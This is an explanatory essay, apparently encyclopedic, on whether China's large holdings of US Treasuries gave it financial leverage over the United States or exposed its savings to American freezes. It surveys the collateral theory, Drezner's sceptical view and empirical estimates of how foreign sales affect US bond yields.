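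Refusing to help Britain in 1956 also cost the United States very little, because its government held only £26 million of sterling, worth about $73 million, at the end of that year. At the end of 2007 China held some $990 billion of American debt by the US count, which tends to be too low, so it would have borne much of the loss from any fall in the dollar that it caused. Washington also had unusually strong bargaining power in 1956, since it could arrange the loan Britain needed within a day and wanted one clear thing in return. China was only one of several large lenders, and others might have taken its place, so Setser urged Washington to agree on a joint response with its allies in advance.

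Suez is good evidence that a creditor can apply pressure without selling anything, but much weaker evidence that such pressure would make a country like the United States give way.

### Who threatened to sell

In August 2007 Congress was considering legislation to make it easier for American companies to seek protection from subsidized Chinese imports. Two Chinese economists, Xia Bin and He Fan, attracted a lot of attention by suggesting that China might use its dollar holdings in response. Neither managed China's reserves. Xia worked at a research centre under the State Council, China's cabinet. He Fan, who made his argument in China Daily, worked at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body.

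It was odd to portray He Fan as threatening the United States, because in 2006 he and another economist had described Asian countries as hostages to the dollar. He wanted China to let the renminbi rise and reduce its exposure. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the State Council had not taken his advice on the exchange rate, and thought it unlikely to take his advice on Treasuries. The economist Menzie Chinn said the threat was not really credible.

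China's recent behaviour supported Chinn's view. In 2005, opposition in Congress effectively stopped CNOOC, a Chinese state oil company, from buying an American rival. Despite this grievance, China added to its already large holdings of American bonds.

Drezner reports that Major General Luo Yuan, one of the officers who wanted to punish the United States over Taiwan in 2010, was blunter, telling a Chinese magazine that China could retaliate by "dumping some U.S. government bonds". Luo was a military researcher and had no more control over the reserves than the two economists did. All three cases fit Drezner's remark about who makes such threats.

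The threats still meant something, because a government that controls the press may find it useful to let a professor or a general say something it can later disown. But such a threat is much weaker than the one Britain faced in 1956. Luo had no power to settle anything with Washington, whereas Humphrey ran the US Treasury, could release the money himself and told the British what they had to do to get it.

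### "Our bankers"

American politicians did more than Chinese officials to spread the idea that China had leverage over the United States. By August 2007 the Council on Foreign Relations was quoting the complaint that it is hard to be tough in negotiations when the Chinese "are our bankers". In April 2008 Hillary Clinton, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, asked, in Setser's wording, how the United States could enforce its trade law against its banker. The remark comes from a campaign statement about trade and jobs in Indiana, so she had good reason to make the country's dependence sound alarming.

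According to an American diplomatic cable from March 2009, which WikiLeaks later published, Clinton, by then Secretary of State, privately asked the Australian prime minister, Kevin Rudd, how to deal toughly with your banker. This is better evidence that a senior official felt constrained than her campaign remark, because she had no votes to win. It doesn't show that she gave anything up, since she was asking how to be tough.

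The comparison with a bank is also misleading, because a bank can sometimes demand its money back early and the owner of a ten-year Treasury note can't. China could wait for the note to mature or sell it to someone else. One possible buyer was the Federal Reserve, which can create the dollars to pay for it.

### The buyer Setser missed

In 2008 Setser suggested that the United States could protect itself by holding more foreign currency, arranging to borrow more from other central banks, planning a joint response with its allies, cutting its budget deficit and importing less oil. He did not suggest that the Federal Reserve could buy the bonds that China no longer wanted.

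Economists had considered how the Federal Reserve would react to a loss of Chinese financing. In 2007 Francis Warnock expected it to cut short-term interest rates if the loss pushed up long-term rates and slowed the economy. In 2009 and 2010 the Federal Reserve went further and bought long-term Agency bonds on a huge scale, just as China was reducing its own holdings of them. The market recovered without the foreign central banks.

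In 2024, Setser admitted that before the autumn of 2008 he and many other observers had "largely missed" the effect of such purchases. He now thinks the Federal Reserve can make long-term interest rates on any bond it is able to buy depend mainly on the short-term rates investors expect, and much less on foreign demand. During the pandemic, the Fed showed that it could buy far more Treasuries than China could sell.

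Setser still thinks the United States would have to adjust if new money from China stopped arriving. He also notes that the 2008 crisis did not really test what would happen if several governments left the dollar together to put pressure on Washington. The Federal Reserve could then hold down bond yields with newly created dollars, but that would not stop the dollar from falling.

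## The view that the United States held China's savings hostage

In the 1990s and 2000s foreign companies built factories in China on a huge scale. They risked having them seized if the ruling Communist Party turned against foreign owners or came into conflict with their governments. Dooley, Folkerts-Landau and Garber (2004) argued in *The US Current Account Deficit and Economic Development* that China's dollar reserves made this risk acceptable. If Beijing seized the factories, Washington could refuse to pay what it owed on the bonds China held. On this view, the reserves that Setser later described as a source of Chinese power gave the United States leverage over China.

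The three economists, who had worked together in Deutsche Bank's research department, described the reserves as collateral, which is property that someone loses by breaking a promise. China's trade surplus was essential to their theory. If China seized foreign factories, Washington couldn't collect goods from China afterwards, so China had to deliver the goods first. For example, Americans already had shoes from Guangdong, and China had a Treasury note in return. If Washington refused to honour the note, Americans would keep the shoes. Summers saw the American deficit as a danger, but Dooley and colleagues thought it could last for many years because it allowed poor countries to build up the collateral that attracted foreign factories.

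### A swap between two countries

They compared the arrangement to a total return swap, a contract in which one party pays whatever an asset earns over a period, including any rise in its price, and receives interest on the asset's starting value. Suppose a hedge fund agrees to pay a bank the total return on $100 million of shares for a year in exchange for 4 percent interest. If the shares pay $2 million in dividends and gain $10 million in value, the fund owes $12 million and the bank owes $4 million, so the fund pays the bank the difference of $8 million.

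The bank worries that the shares will do very well and the fund won't pay, so it asks the fund for collateral at the start and for more as the shares rise. If the fund doesn't provide it, the contract ends and the bank takes what it is owed from the collateral it already has.

China is in the hedge fund's position. It promises foreign companies the total return on their Chinese factories, meaning the profits and any increase in the factories' value. The United States pays fixed interest on China's Treasuries. China has to post collateral because investors trust its promise less than America's.

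Nobody signed such a contract. The companies own their factories, the Chinese central bank owns its bonds, and the two claims are normally unrelated. Dooley and colleagues thought the governments would offset them only after a default.

The comparison explains why equal investments would not be enough. Suppose foreigners put $100 million into factories in China and China puts $100 million into Treasuries. If the factories double in value, China could seize $200 million of property and lose only $100 million of bonds. As its development succeeds and the factories gain value, China therefore has to add to its reserves by lending more to the United States.

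### The calculation for 2003

To test the theory, Dooley and colleagues estimated how much collateral private dealers would have demanded from China. Dealers wanted collateral worth 10 percent of the contract for a swap on the S&P 500 index of American shares, and 50 percent for one on shares in Gazprom, the Russian gas company. They wanted a similar percentage for swaps on shares in Chinese companies.

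By the end of 2003, foreigners had put $426 billion into factories and other direct investments in China. Collateral of 50 percent on that investment came to $213 billion. Dooley and colleagues also assumed that the investments gained 10 percent of their book value every year, and they required full collateral on those gains. This added $244 billion for the period since 1991, including $43 billion for 2003, and brought the total requirement to $457 billion. China's reserves were $408 billion, which they called "clearly the right order of magnitude".

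Dooley, Garber and Folkerts-Landau (2007), in *The Two Crises of International Economics*, corrected this calculation, which had left out gains on earlier gains. With that correction and slightly higher investment figures, the requirement for 2003 rose to $520 billion. They then extended the calculation to 2006 using the same 50 percent and 10 percent rates.

| End of year | Collateral required, 2004 version ($ billion) | Collateral required, 2007 version ($ billion) | Reserves held ($ billion) | Reserves as share of 2007 version |
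|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 142 | 137 | 143 | 104% |
| 2000 | 277 | 289 | 168 | 58% |
| 2003 | 457 | 520 | 408 | 78% |
| 2004 | – | 627 | 615 | 98% |
| 2006 | – | 913 | 1,069 | 117% |

China's reserves were never wildly out of line with the requirement, and the later years are a fair test because Dooley and colleagues had already fixed their assumptions. But the match is looser than the 2003 figures suggest. In 2000 China had little more than half of the collateral that the theory required. A bank holding so little collateral would have ended the swap, but foreign companies invested another $44 billion in China that year, about as much as in 1997, when the collateral was sufficient.

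After 2004, China's reserves grew faster than the theory can explain, reaching $1,528 billion at the end of 2007. By the same method, investors would have needed that much collateral only if foreigners had invested almost $1 trillion in China in a single year, compared with $93 billion in 2006. Dooley, Folkerts-Landau and Garber (2022), in *US Sanctions Reinforce the Dollar's Dominance*, reported that their updates over the years had confirmed the original finding. But if China held far more than investors needed, their need for collateral can't explain why it bought so much, even though the extra reserves would not have made them feel less safe.

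The result also depends heavily on the assumed 10 percent gain. At 5 percent, the 2004 version would have required about $335 billion for 2003, and at 15 percent about $579 billion. Dooley later suggested that China might need two or three times as much collateral as a private borrower, because investors could not be sure of receiving any of it after a seizure. The 2003 requirement would then have been between $914 billion and $1,371 billion, far more than China's $408 billion.

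Even a close match would be weak evidence, because China's exchange rate policy would have made foreign investment and reserves rise together even if no investor had worried about a seizure. A cheap renminbi attracted foreign companies that wanted to make goods for export. When they brought in dollars to build their plants, and later when they sold their goods abroad, the central bank kept the renminbi cheap by buying dollars, which added to its reserves.

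The reserves were also probably too small to deter a seizure. The 2007 version valued foreign investments in China, including their gains, at $749 billion at the end of 2003. If Beijing had seized them all and lost all $408 billion of its reserves, it would have come out ahead unless the factories lost more than 45 percent of their value after the seizure. Dooley and colleagues had counted another $397 billion of private Chinese claims on foreigners as the fixed-interest side of the swap, and losing those too would have made the seizure a bad bargain. But they wrote in 2007 that the United States had seized or frozen only the assets of governments and similar bodies.

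Seized factories might well have lost 45 percent of their value. A shoe factory that supplies an American chain, for example, is worth much less if the chain stops ordering. Companies would also have stopped building new factories. These losses would have given Beijing a good reason to leave foreign owners alone even if it had held no Treasuries.

### Collateral by accident

China bought its reserves to hold down the renminbi, not to reassure foreign investors. In the Mercatus Center interview *Michael Dooley on the International Monetary System*, Dooley accepted this and called China's success "98% an accident", though he said his co-authors disliked the idea. But he argued that collateral works just as well whatever the owner's reason for acquiring it.

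That is right about Beijing's incentives, since a government that could lose its savings has a reason for restraint even if it saved the money for another purpose. But the theory also has to explain why foreign companies invested, and it can do so only if they believed, at least vaguely, that the reserves protected them. In 2007 Dooley and colleagues admitted that they had not heard of any client basing investment calculations on this collateral. Their clients were confident that their investments were safe, and Dooley and colleagues took this as a sign that the collateral was working. But that confidence could equally have come from knowing how badly China wanted jobs and exports.

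Most of the investors were not American either. The economists Eswar Prasad, Raghuram Rajan and Arvind Subramanian asked why Chinese holdings of American bonds should reassure companies from South Korea or Taiwan. Dooley and colleagues replied that the bonds protected everyone, like a military alliance. They couldn't imagine Japan seizing Chinese government assets, whereas the United States had often frozen foreign ones. This reply works only if Washington would risk a financial conflict with China to protect a Korean company's factory.

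The theory did better as a forecast. Roubini and Setser (2005), in *Will the Bretton Woods 2 Regime Unravel Soon?*, thought the arrangement might have difficulty lasting another two years, partly because of China's mounting losses on its dollars, while Dooley and colleagues expected it to survive much longer. It did survive, and the dollar rose in the 2008 crisis instead of collapsing. But a Chinese government determined to protect its exporters would have kept buying dollars anyway, so the arrangement's survival doesn't show that the bonds served as collateral.

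### Who owns the threat

In April 2022, Dooley and colleagues argued that the freeze on Russia's reserves, which followed its invasion of Ukraine that February, would strengthen the dollar. Many commentators expected the freeze to weaken the dollar by scaring other governments away from it.

Dooley and colleagues agreed that large reserves were a threat, but wrote that "the threat is owned by the US, not the reserve holder". They expected the United States to immediately freeze the dollars of any government that tried to dump them. Economists had told them for years that the United States would never take another country's reserves, because nobody would then want to hold dollars. Dooley and colleagues thought governments held dollars partly because the United States was willing to take them, since foreign investors would trust a risky government more if they knew it would be punished for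 seizing their property.

The freeze made that punishment more believable, so the same reserves should now restrain a government more. The sanctions also reached beyond central bank reserves to Russian banks and private yachts, so a government and its wealthy friends had more to lose than investors had thought.

But Russia had gone to war with hundreds of billions of dollars within its opponents' reach. Dooley called this choice apparently irrational, but a simpler explanation is that Moscow did not expect to lose the money. Dooley and colleagues noted that Russian officials seemed surprised by the freeze, and Dooley said that six months earlier he would not have expected so many countries to cooperate with Washington. If so, the deterrent may have failed because it wasn't credible, and the freeze has since made it somewhat more credible.

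It may also have failed because the Russian government wanted Ukraine more than it wanted the money. Dooley and colleagues accepted that investors might now demand more collateral from risky countries, and that some of those countries might leave the system rather than provide it. They expected this effect to be temporary and concluded that demand for dollars would grow. But they thought China starting to prepare to leave would matter far more.

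### Alarm in Beijing

The freeze alarmed Chinese officials and economists. Setser writes that China's dollar bonds began to look less like leverage over the United States and more like "a financial hostage that the US might seize" in a crisis over Taiwan. Contractor's *China discusses protecting assets from US sanctions with banks*, a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report, describes an emergency meeting on April 22, 2022. Officials from China's central bank and finance ministry asked Chinese and foreign banks how to protect the country's overseas assets from sanctions like those on Russia. The Financial Times article, which Energy Bulletin reprinted, said the officials feared China would face similar sanctions in a regional military conflict or another crisis.

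Yu Yongding, an economist and former member of the monetary policy committee of China's central bank, was the most outspoken critic of the country's exposure. According to the South China Morning Post's *US sanctions threat if China aids Russia stirs fear in Beijing*, Yu warned that sanctions like those on Russia could put China's overseas assets in danger of "turning to zero". His *America Has Stopped Playing by the Monetary Rules* (2022) explained why the freeze on Russia's reserves had come as such a shock. Britain and Russia had kept paying their debts to each other during the Crimean War, and Chinese economists had considered the earlier US freezes of Iranian, Venezuelan and Afghan reserves exceptional.

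Yu had argued for decades that China held too many dollars, because they earned little and might fall in value. The usual remedy was to spread the money among more currencies and assets. Yu now thought this might be pointless, since the countries that issued the main reserve currencies could freeze all of it in an instant. Yu answered "I don't know" when asked what China could do instead.

By the end of the month, Yu (2022) had proposed in *A lesson from Russia's forex freeze* that China stop buying Treasuries and gradually reduce its holdings without disrupting the market. Yu also suggested buying more gold, building payment systems that the United States could not block, and importing more, including from America, so that China would get real goods in exchange for its American IOUs. Denominating the bonds in renminbi would not help, because the United States would still have to pay them.

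Yu also wanted China to strengthen its protection of foreign investors and guarantee their right to take their profits home. The collateral theory predicts that a government will do this when it fears for its reserves, but Yu did not explain the proposal, and China had other reasons to want foreign investment. Yu's other proposals count against the theory. Dooley and colleagues expected the freeze to increase demand for dollars, but Yu took it as a reason to hold fewer.

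Yu was no longer an official, and his advice does not show what the government decided. Setser found no noticeable shift in the Chinese state's foreign portfolio after the freeze, but Carnegie Endowment's *China's Dollar Dilemma* (2024) described growing pressure on Chinese policymakers to reduce the financial system's dependence on the dollar. In April 2025, with President Trump's new tariffs on Chinese goods at 84 percent, Yu again warned that China's overseas assets were in danger, according to Li's *Economist says China's overseas assets at risk*.

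### The dollar trap

China may have failed to act on its alarm because it had nowhere else to put the money. Prasad (2014), in *The Dollar Trap*, argued that the dollar would remain the world's ultimate safe haven despite its flaws. The financial crisis started in the United States, yet it strengthened the dollar's position. Brookings' *If Not the Dollar, Then What?* quotes Prasad's explanation that the crisis had made the government bonds of the euro zone, Japan and Britain look shakier as well.

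The freeze of Russia's reserves in 2022 made it harder for China to protect its savings. Before then, a government that feared American sanctions could move its money into euros. Setser points out that euros offer no protection if the United States and its main allies act together. The Chinese state also has $5 trillion to $6 trillion of foreign assets, which is too much to hide, and no friendly country has an economy large enough to absorb them.

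China also cannot simply bring the money home. As long as it sells more abroad than it buys, it acquires more claims on foreigners, and someone in China has to hold them. The state could shift them to private owners by letting more money leave the country, or, as Yu suggested, China could spend them by running trade deficits. Either would mean changing policies Beijing had followed for decades.

This explains why China's savings stayed within American reach without treating them as collateral. Dooley and colleagues thought a government would leave its reserves there because moving them would frighten off foreign investors. Prasad argues that it would leave them there because the alternatives are worse. The savings are equally exposed either way, but in Prasad's account China doesn't get reassured investors in return.

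### What would cost China its bonds?

A private swap sets out exactly when one party can take the other's collateral, and a court can enforce the terms. In 2007 Dooley and colleagues wrote that their international version would also need a well-defined trigger, and they had in mind a government seizing foreign companies' assets. By 2022 they conceded that the trigger was "not known ex ante", or in advance, and might be anything from expropriation to "military adventures". Washington froze Russia's reserves because Russia had invaded a neighbour, not to enforce a bargain about factories.

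A vague trigger may deter a wider range of hostile acts, but it gives foreign factories less protection. Suppose Beijing has $1 trillion at stake and sees a 60 percent chance of losing the money if it seizes the factories, but only a 10 percent chance if it leaves them alone. Leaving them alone then saves Beijing an expected $500 billion. If tension over Taiwan raises the 10 percent chance to 40 percent, leaving them alone saves only $200 billion.

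A freeze could end the protection that China's reserves give foreign companies. If Washington froze the reserves over Taiwan, Beijing could seize foreign factories without putting the reserves at further risk, unless Washington had offered to release them in exchange for leaving the factories alone. The companies would lose their collateral when they most needed it. Beijing could also use their factories as hostages, since they would be the most obvious thing to take in return.

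The other weakness is the problem Williamson described, in which the holder of a hostage would like to keep it. The United States would gain by cancelling its debt to China. Dooley and colleagues recognized that the arrangement works only if everyone expects Washington to cancel the debt solely in response to misconduct. But Washington, which would benefit from the penalty, also decides what counts as misconduct.

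A freeze is less tempting than outright default, because the United States would still owe the money. But it is easier to defend to American voters than reducing the value of the debt through inflation, because a freeze can be aimed at China alone, while inflation would also hurt American savers. Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, said in March 2009 that he was worried about the safety of China's American assets and asked the United States to honour its commitments.

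Fear that other lenders will leave is the main restraint on Washington. Dooley and colleagues point out that the United States has frozen foreign assets many times without damaging the dollar's position, and they think lenders accept such penalties when the owner's behaviour justifies them. But if Prasad is right that lenders have nowhere better to go, they might stay even if they thought a freeze was unjustified.

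## The view that the holdings gave neither side much power

Setser and Dooley disagreed about which government could use the debt as a threat, but both took the threat seriously. Drezner (2009), in *Bad Debts*, thought that policymakers had exaggerated how much power credit gives one great power over another. He argued that lending helped China resist American pressure but did not let it make the United States change its policies. If he is right, neither government could use the debt to put much pressure on the other.

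### Resisting and compelling

Large reserves protect a government because it doesn't need to borrow. The IMF can demand economic policy changes from a country that needs a loan, but China did not need one. Drezner reports that from 2006 China effectively vetoed any IMF discussion of whether its currency was misaligned. American complaints about the exchange rate had little more effect. Sharma (2010) reports in *China as the World's Creditor* that China let the renminbi gain 21 percent against the dollar between 2005 and 2008, then held it at about 6.83 to the dollar when the financial crisis hurt its exporters.

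Compelling another government is harder, because it has to give up something it wants. China managed this with small or needy countries. In 2007 China bought $300 million of Costa Rica's bonds and gave the country $150 million in aid, in exchange for switching its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing. In February 2009 Chinese banks signed deals worth more than $40 billion with state oil firms in Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Brazil, which secured oil for China for decades. Drezner thinks China got good terms because those countries, unlike the United States, had trouble borrowing elsewhere.

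It isn't always clear whether a creditor is resisting pressure or compelling its debtor to act. The National Interest's *Nouveau Riche* cited a New York Times report from the financial crisis that the Bush administration had stopped criticizing China's currency policy because it needed China to buy the bonds that would pay for its bank bailout. Under Drezner's theory, this could count as China resisting pressure. But if the report was right, China's lending had also changed Washington's behavior.

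### What a creditor needs

Drezner drew on research into economic sanctions to identify when a creditor can coerce a debtor. *International financial and monetary relations*, a set of university course notes, lists his conditions. The debtor must lack other sources of credit, retaliation must do the creditor little harm, and the two must expect little future conflict. It also matters whether the debtor has promised to hold its currency at a fixed rate. Drezner adds that financial pressure works best when creditors act together.

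China did badly on nearly all of these. The United States had many other lenders. At the end of 2012 China owned about 12 percent of the Treasuries held outside the US government's own trust funds, according to the Congressional Research Service. A joint attack would have needed Japan's help, and Japan owned almost as many Treasuries as China and relied on the United States for its defence. The dollar also floated, so Washington had no exchange rate to defend.

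Coercion would also have hurt China, by reducing its exports and drawing criticism at home. Officials at the China Investment Corporation, a state fund, had already faced fierce domestic criticism over their 2007 investment in Blackstone, an American investment firm whose shares then fell by 40 percent. Drezner thought the losses from abandoning the dollar would be far larger than the loss on Blackstone.

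The condition about future conflict is less obvious. Suppose China threatens to sell bonds unless Washington cancels an arms sale to Taiwan. The bond sale would cost the United States $50 billion, and Washington values the arms sale at $20 billion. If the two countries would never have another dispute, Washington should give in. But if it expects three more such demands, giving in every time would cost $80 billion, so it does better to refuse now and lose $50 billion, provided that one refusal ends the demands. The United States and China are in roughly this position because they expect to quarrel over Taiwan for decades.

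Britain met most of these conditions in the Suez crisis. As an American ally, it also had little reason to fear a long series of such demands.

Setser eventually accepted much of this. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Can Now Organize Its Own (Financial) Coalitions of the Willing*, he wrote that he and others who had speculated about China's leverage had "over-egged the pudding", and credited Drezner with pointing this out. He noted that debt had constrained Greece much more than it had the United States, and that Germany had turned out to be the creditor with leverage. Greece borrowed in euros, which it could not create, and its private lenders had lost confidence in it.

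### The two disputes Drezner studied

Drezner tested his argument on two disputes from around 2008, one over rules for state investment funds and one over the safety of China's American investments. Both were about economic policy, where governments usually care less about winning than in military matters, so if China could not get its way on these, it was unlikely to do so on Taiwan.

The dispute over investment funds began soon after China set up the China Investment Corporation, a sovereign wealth fund, with $200 billion in September 2007. These state-owned funds buy riskier assets than central banks normally do, such as shares in foreign companies. American and European politicians worried that the funds would invest for political reasons. The G7 countries proposed a list of best practices, and the IMF started work on a code of conduct.

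China did not want the countries receiving its money to impose rules on it. According to China Economic Review's *CIC official rejects need for Western guidelines*, Jesse Wang, chief risk officer of the China Investment Corporation (CIC), saw no need for the G7's list and said it would be "very stupid" to use a sovereign wealth fund to pursue national strategies abroad. In March 2008, Beijing Review reported that the foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, had said everyone involved should set the rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *SWFs to IMF*, the code was making no progress.

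In September 2008, sovereign wealth funds from 26 countries, including China, met in Santiago to discuss a draft code. *China Joins Hands with Major SWFs to Set Ground Rules* (Lin and Zuo, 2008) described it as voluntary and brokered by the IMF. China accepted what became known as the Santiago Principles, which Drezner counts as a win for the countries that received the investment.

It was a small win, since the code was voluntary and the funds had helped write it, much as Yang had asked. The Heritage Foundation's *Chinese Foreign Investment* acknowledged that China had embraced the principles but still complained of a serious lack of transparency. The case also fits only part of Drezner's theory. He thought China's money was useful for resisting pressure, but China gave some ground here even though it was trying to resist.

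In the other dispute, China wanted the United States to protect Chinese investments, some of which had already gone badly. Thompson (2019) writes that the agency that manages China's reserves had invested in Washington Mutual, an American bank, and did not expect the US government to take it over. The China Investment Corporation had $5.4 billion in a money-market fund that collapsed after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. By early 2009 Beijing had told its investment agencies to avoid any dollar asset that looked risky.

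Drezner's introduction quotes Gao Xiqing, who ran the China Investment Corporation, advising Americans to "be nice to the countries that lend you money". In December 2008 Vice Premier Wang Qishan urged Washington to do whatever was needed to keep China's assets safe. When Premier Wen Jiabao repeated the request the following March, Sharma writes, President Obama replied that every investor could have "absolute confidence" in American investments. Obama also promised to support a bigger Chinese vote in the IMF, where China had 3.7 percent of the votes and the United States 17 percent.

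China got reassurance but little control over the policies that worried it. Its officials feared that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases would weaken the dollar or cause inflation, and so reduce the value of China's Treasuries. In August 2011 a China Daily editorial warned that if the Fed announced a third round of purchases, China would stop buying American debt and gradually reduce its holdings. The Fed did so in September 2012. China's central bank governor, Zhou Xiaochuan, had no more success with his 2009 proposal to replace the dollar as the world's reserve currency with one managed by the IMF.

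Washington's rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac protected China's Agency bonds, though Drezner argues that Chinese influence was not decisive. With that possible exception, both cases support his view that China could not dictate American economic policy. They are weaker evidence about whether threats would work, because the Chinese government did not formally threaten in either case to sell its Treasuries unless it got what it wanted.

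### Where the money would go

Michael Pettis, a finance professor at Peking University, pointed out in *The China Capital Surge* (2010) that China could not simply sell its Treasuries and bring the money home. It would have to exchange them for other foreign assets, such as shares, bank deposits or loans, because its central bank has to keep buying foreign assets as long as China runs a trade surplus and holds down the renminbi.

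If China sold $100 billion of Treasuries and bought American corporate bonds, the sellers of those bonds would have $100 billion in cash to invest, and some of it would go back into Treasuries. Treasury yields might rise slightly, but the extra yield that investors demand on riskier assets would fall by about as much, so borrowing costs for Americans as a whole would hardly change.

If China bought euro or yen assets instead, the dollar would fall sharply, helping American exporters and hurting European or Japanese ones. Pettis expected their governments to retaliate against Chinese trade, and noted that Japan was already worried by reports that China was buying more yen. If China bought oil or metals, the dollars would go to the countries exporting them, which would then have to invest the money somewhere.

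China could also use the money to buy assets at home, but it would first have to buy renminbi, which it had spent years selling to keep the currency cheap. The exchange rate would soar, wiping out China's export industry and causing mass unemployment. Pettis concluded that a large sale would either make little difference to the United States or hurt China far more.

Pettis also doubted that Chinese lending was much of a favour. A country that receives more foreign capital than it sends abroad must run a matching trade deficit, and because many Americans were out of work in 2010, he thought a smaller deficit would be welcome. He was more worried that China, Japan and Germany would all send more money to the United States because Europe's indebted countries could no longer absorb it.

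Pettis's accounting shows that somebody will end up holding the Treasuries, but not what price they will pay or how much damage a sudden change of owners might do before prices settle. The total can also obscure problems in a single market, which is why Setser still defends his point that China could do harm just by rearranging its American assets. If China sold Agency bonds and bought Treasuries, the government would borrow more cheaply while home buyers might pay higher mortgage rates.

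### Why the amount of debt matters

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Global Imbalances and Power Imbalances* that China's power depends on how much worse off the United States would be if China carried out a threat to sell its US bonds. When investors are sure that a government will pay its debts, others will buy the bonds at almost the same price. The government might even profit. If China's hurried selling pushed a bond from $100 to $99, the US Treasury could buy it back for $99, sell a new one for $100 and keep the dollar.

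With a much larger debt, there might be two outcomes. If investors trust the government, interest rates stay low and it can afford to pay. If they don't, they demand higher rates, which give the government more reason to default or let its currency lose value, as investors feared. A large Chinese sale could then do serious harm by persuading other investors to sell. Clayton and colleagues don't estimate how much debt this would take, and they leave it to future research to measure how bond prices respond.

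The argument that China lacks leverage depends partly on American finances staying sound. Derek Scissors, a China analyst at the Heritage Foundation, thought China had little or no leverage, but the Congressional Research Service quotes his warning that years of huge US deficits could shift the balance towards Beijing.

A debtor doesn't gain much leverage from a large debt either, as long as it needs to keep borrowing. In August 2011, just after a fight in Congress over the federal debt limit, Vice President Joe Biden told an audience at Sichuan University that the United States could not afford to default. He meant to reassure his hosts, but he was also conceding that Washington could not credibly threaten default in an ordinary dispute.

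### The Pentagon's answer

American politicians had worried for years that China might sell its US bonds. In 2006 Senator Richard Shelby asked what would happen if China dumped them all at once, and in 2007 Hillary Clinton wrote that decisions made in Beijing, Shanghai and Tokyo could too easily hold the country hostage. Two bills introduced in the 2011–12 Congress would have required the president to report quarterly on the risks of foreign-held debt and to draw up a plan if any country's holdings posed an unacceptable risk. In the conference report on the defence act for 2012, Congress also ordered the Secretary of Defense to assess the risk from China's holdings.

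The Pentagon consulted the Treasury, the State Department and the head of national intelligence, and in July 2012 it sent Congress its answer, which was five pages long according to The Washington Times (2012). It found that using Treasuries as a weapon would have limited effect and would probably harm China more than the United States. The City Wire's *Pentagon*, which carried a Bloomberg report on the assessment, gives the main reasons. A sudden sale could briefly disrupt markets and raise interest rates, but the Federal Reserve was "fully capable" of buying whatever China dumped. China would lose money on its bonds and damage its reputation as a financial partner.

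The Pentagon went further than Drezner. He thought China's money improved its ability to deter, by which he mainly meant its ability to resist American demands. The Pentagon concluded that the bonds gave China no way to deter the United States in peacetime, a crisis or a war. That is a strong claim for a five-page report, and the US government had an interest in making it, because admitting that a sale would hurt might have encouraged China to threaten one.

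### If Beijing stopped counting the cost

Scissors agreed that China's holdings were a side issue in normal times. But he told Bloomberg that if a war started, China would "attack the U.S. bond market and accept the ensuing financial losses". Kevin Freeman, a financial consultant, likewise told The Washington Times that Beijing might accept short-term pain to achieve larger goals. His point about motives doesn't depend on his earlier suggestion, which senior officials disputed, that sabotage might have caused the 2008 crash. Clayton and colleagues write that China might accept losses to discredit American bonds if it wanted investors to buy Chinese ones instead.

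The best reply to the sceptics is that, in a war over Taiwan, China might already have lost the exports and savings that Drezner and Pettis both assume it wants to protect. If trade with the United States had stopped, a stronger renminbi would not lose China any American customers. If Beijing expected Washington to freeze its bonds, it would lose nothing by selling them first, even at a very low price, so selling would not have to be reckless.

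But a sale could fail even if it cost China little. The Federal Reserve could buy the bonds, and Washington could freeze them before China had sold many. A sale also would not easily force the United States to back down, because Washington would expect further conflict and China would have no bonds left to threaten it with. And if Beijing had already accepted the loss of its bonds, they would do little to restrain it.

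## What a Chinese sale of Treasuries would do

According to the Hudson Institute commentary, a Chinese sale would send American interest rates soaring, while the Pentagon expected it to have limited effect. Economists have tried to estimate the effect by studying how yields moved when foreign governments bought and sold Treasuries in the past. Their estimates for a $100 billion sale range from no effect to a rise in yields of more than one percentage point.

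### Why the effect is hard to measure

Foreign governments often sell Treasuries for reasons that also move yields, so comparing yields in months when they sold with yields in months when they bought can mislead. Suppose a global recession looks likely and investors rush into safe assets, which on its own would lower the ten-year yield by 60 basis points. Money also leaves poorer countries, and their central banks sell $100 billion of Treasuries to support their currencies, which on its own would raise the yield by 40 basis points. The yield falls by 20 basis points, and the sale appears to have lowered it.

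Ahmed and Rebucci (2022) found in *Dollar Reserves and U.S. Yields* that foreign governments tend to buy Treasuries in global booms, when yields are rising anyway, and to sell them in slumps. This makes the effect of their trades on yields hard to see, and the Federal Reserve makes it harder by buying bonds in slumps, just as foreign governments are selling.

Yields may also influence the sales. If governments sell when Treasuries are expensive, their sales will coincide with low yields even though selling pushes yields up. In *Foreign Holdings of U.S. Treasuries and U.S. Treasury Yields*, Beltran, Kretchmer and colleagues (2012) doubted many economists' assumption that central banks ignore prices because they hold reserves for safety or to manage their currencies. Two-thirds of central banks employed outside managers, and surveys suggested that they behaved much like private investors.

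Looking at a single announcement avoids some of these problems, because traders react before much else can change. On July 21, 2005, China loosened its peg to the dollar, a sign that it would need fewer Treasuries, and the ten-year yield rose 7 basis points. But traders had to guess how many fewer China would buy, so the rise doesn't show how much yields change per $100 billion of purchases.

### What the studies found

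Francis and Veronica Warnock published the best-known early estimate in 2009. Using data from 1984 to 2005, they compared American yields with foreign governments' purchases of Treasuries and Agency bonds over the previous twelve months, and assumed that yields did not affect those purchases. According to Ahmed and Rebucci, the Warnocks' results imply that a $100 billion sale raises yields by 34 to 68 basis points.

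Francis Warnock later found some support for that assumption in *Foreign Investors and U.S. Treasuries* (Tabova and Warnock 2021), which used confidential records of the individual bonds that foreigners held between 2003 and 2019. Private foreign investors bought more Treasuries when yields were relatively high, but foreign governments did not appear to. This finding helps with the second problem but not the first, since a government that ignores yields can still sell in a recession.

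Beltran and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, looked for Treasury purchases made for reasons unrelated to American yields. Their main source was Japan, whose finance ministry buys dollars when it wants a weaker yen and puts many of them into Treasuries. If it buys only to weaken the yen, any change in American yields that follows is probably an effect of the purchases. The researchers also used disruptions to the oil supply, which change how much money oil exporters have to invest.

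Beltran and colleagues used monthly data from 1994 to mid-2007 to estimate that if foreign governments' purchases fell by $100 billion in a month, the five-year yield would rise by about 40 to 60 basis points at first. Higher yields would then attract private foreign investors, whose purchases would reduce the lasting rise to about 20 basis points. By that measure, the roughly $1.1 trillion of Treasuries that China had bought was keeping the five-year yield about two percentage points lower.

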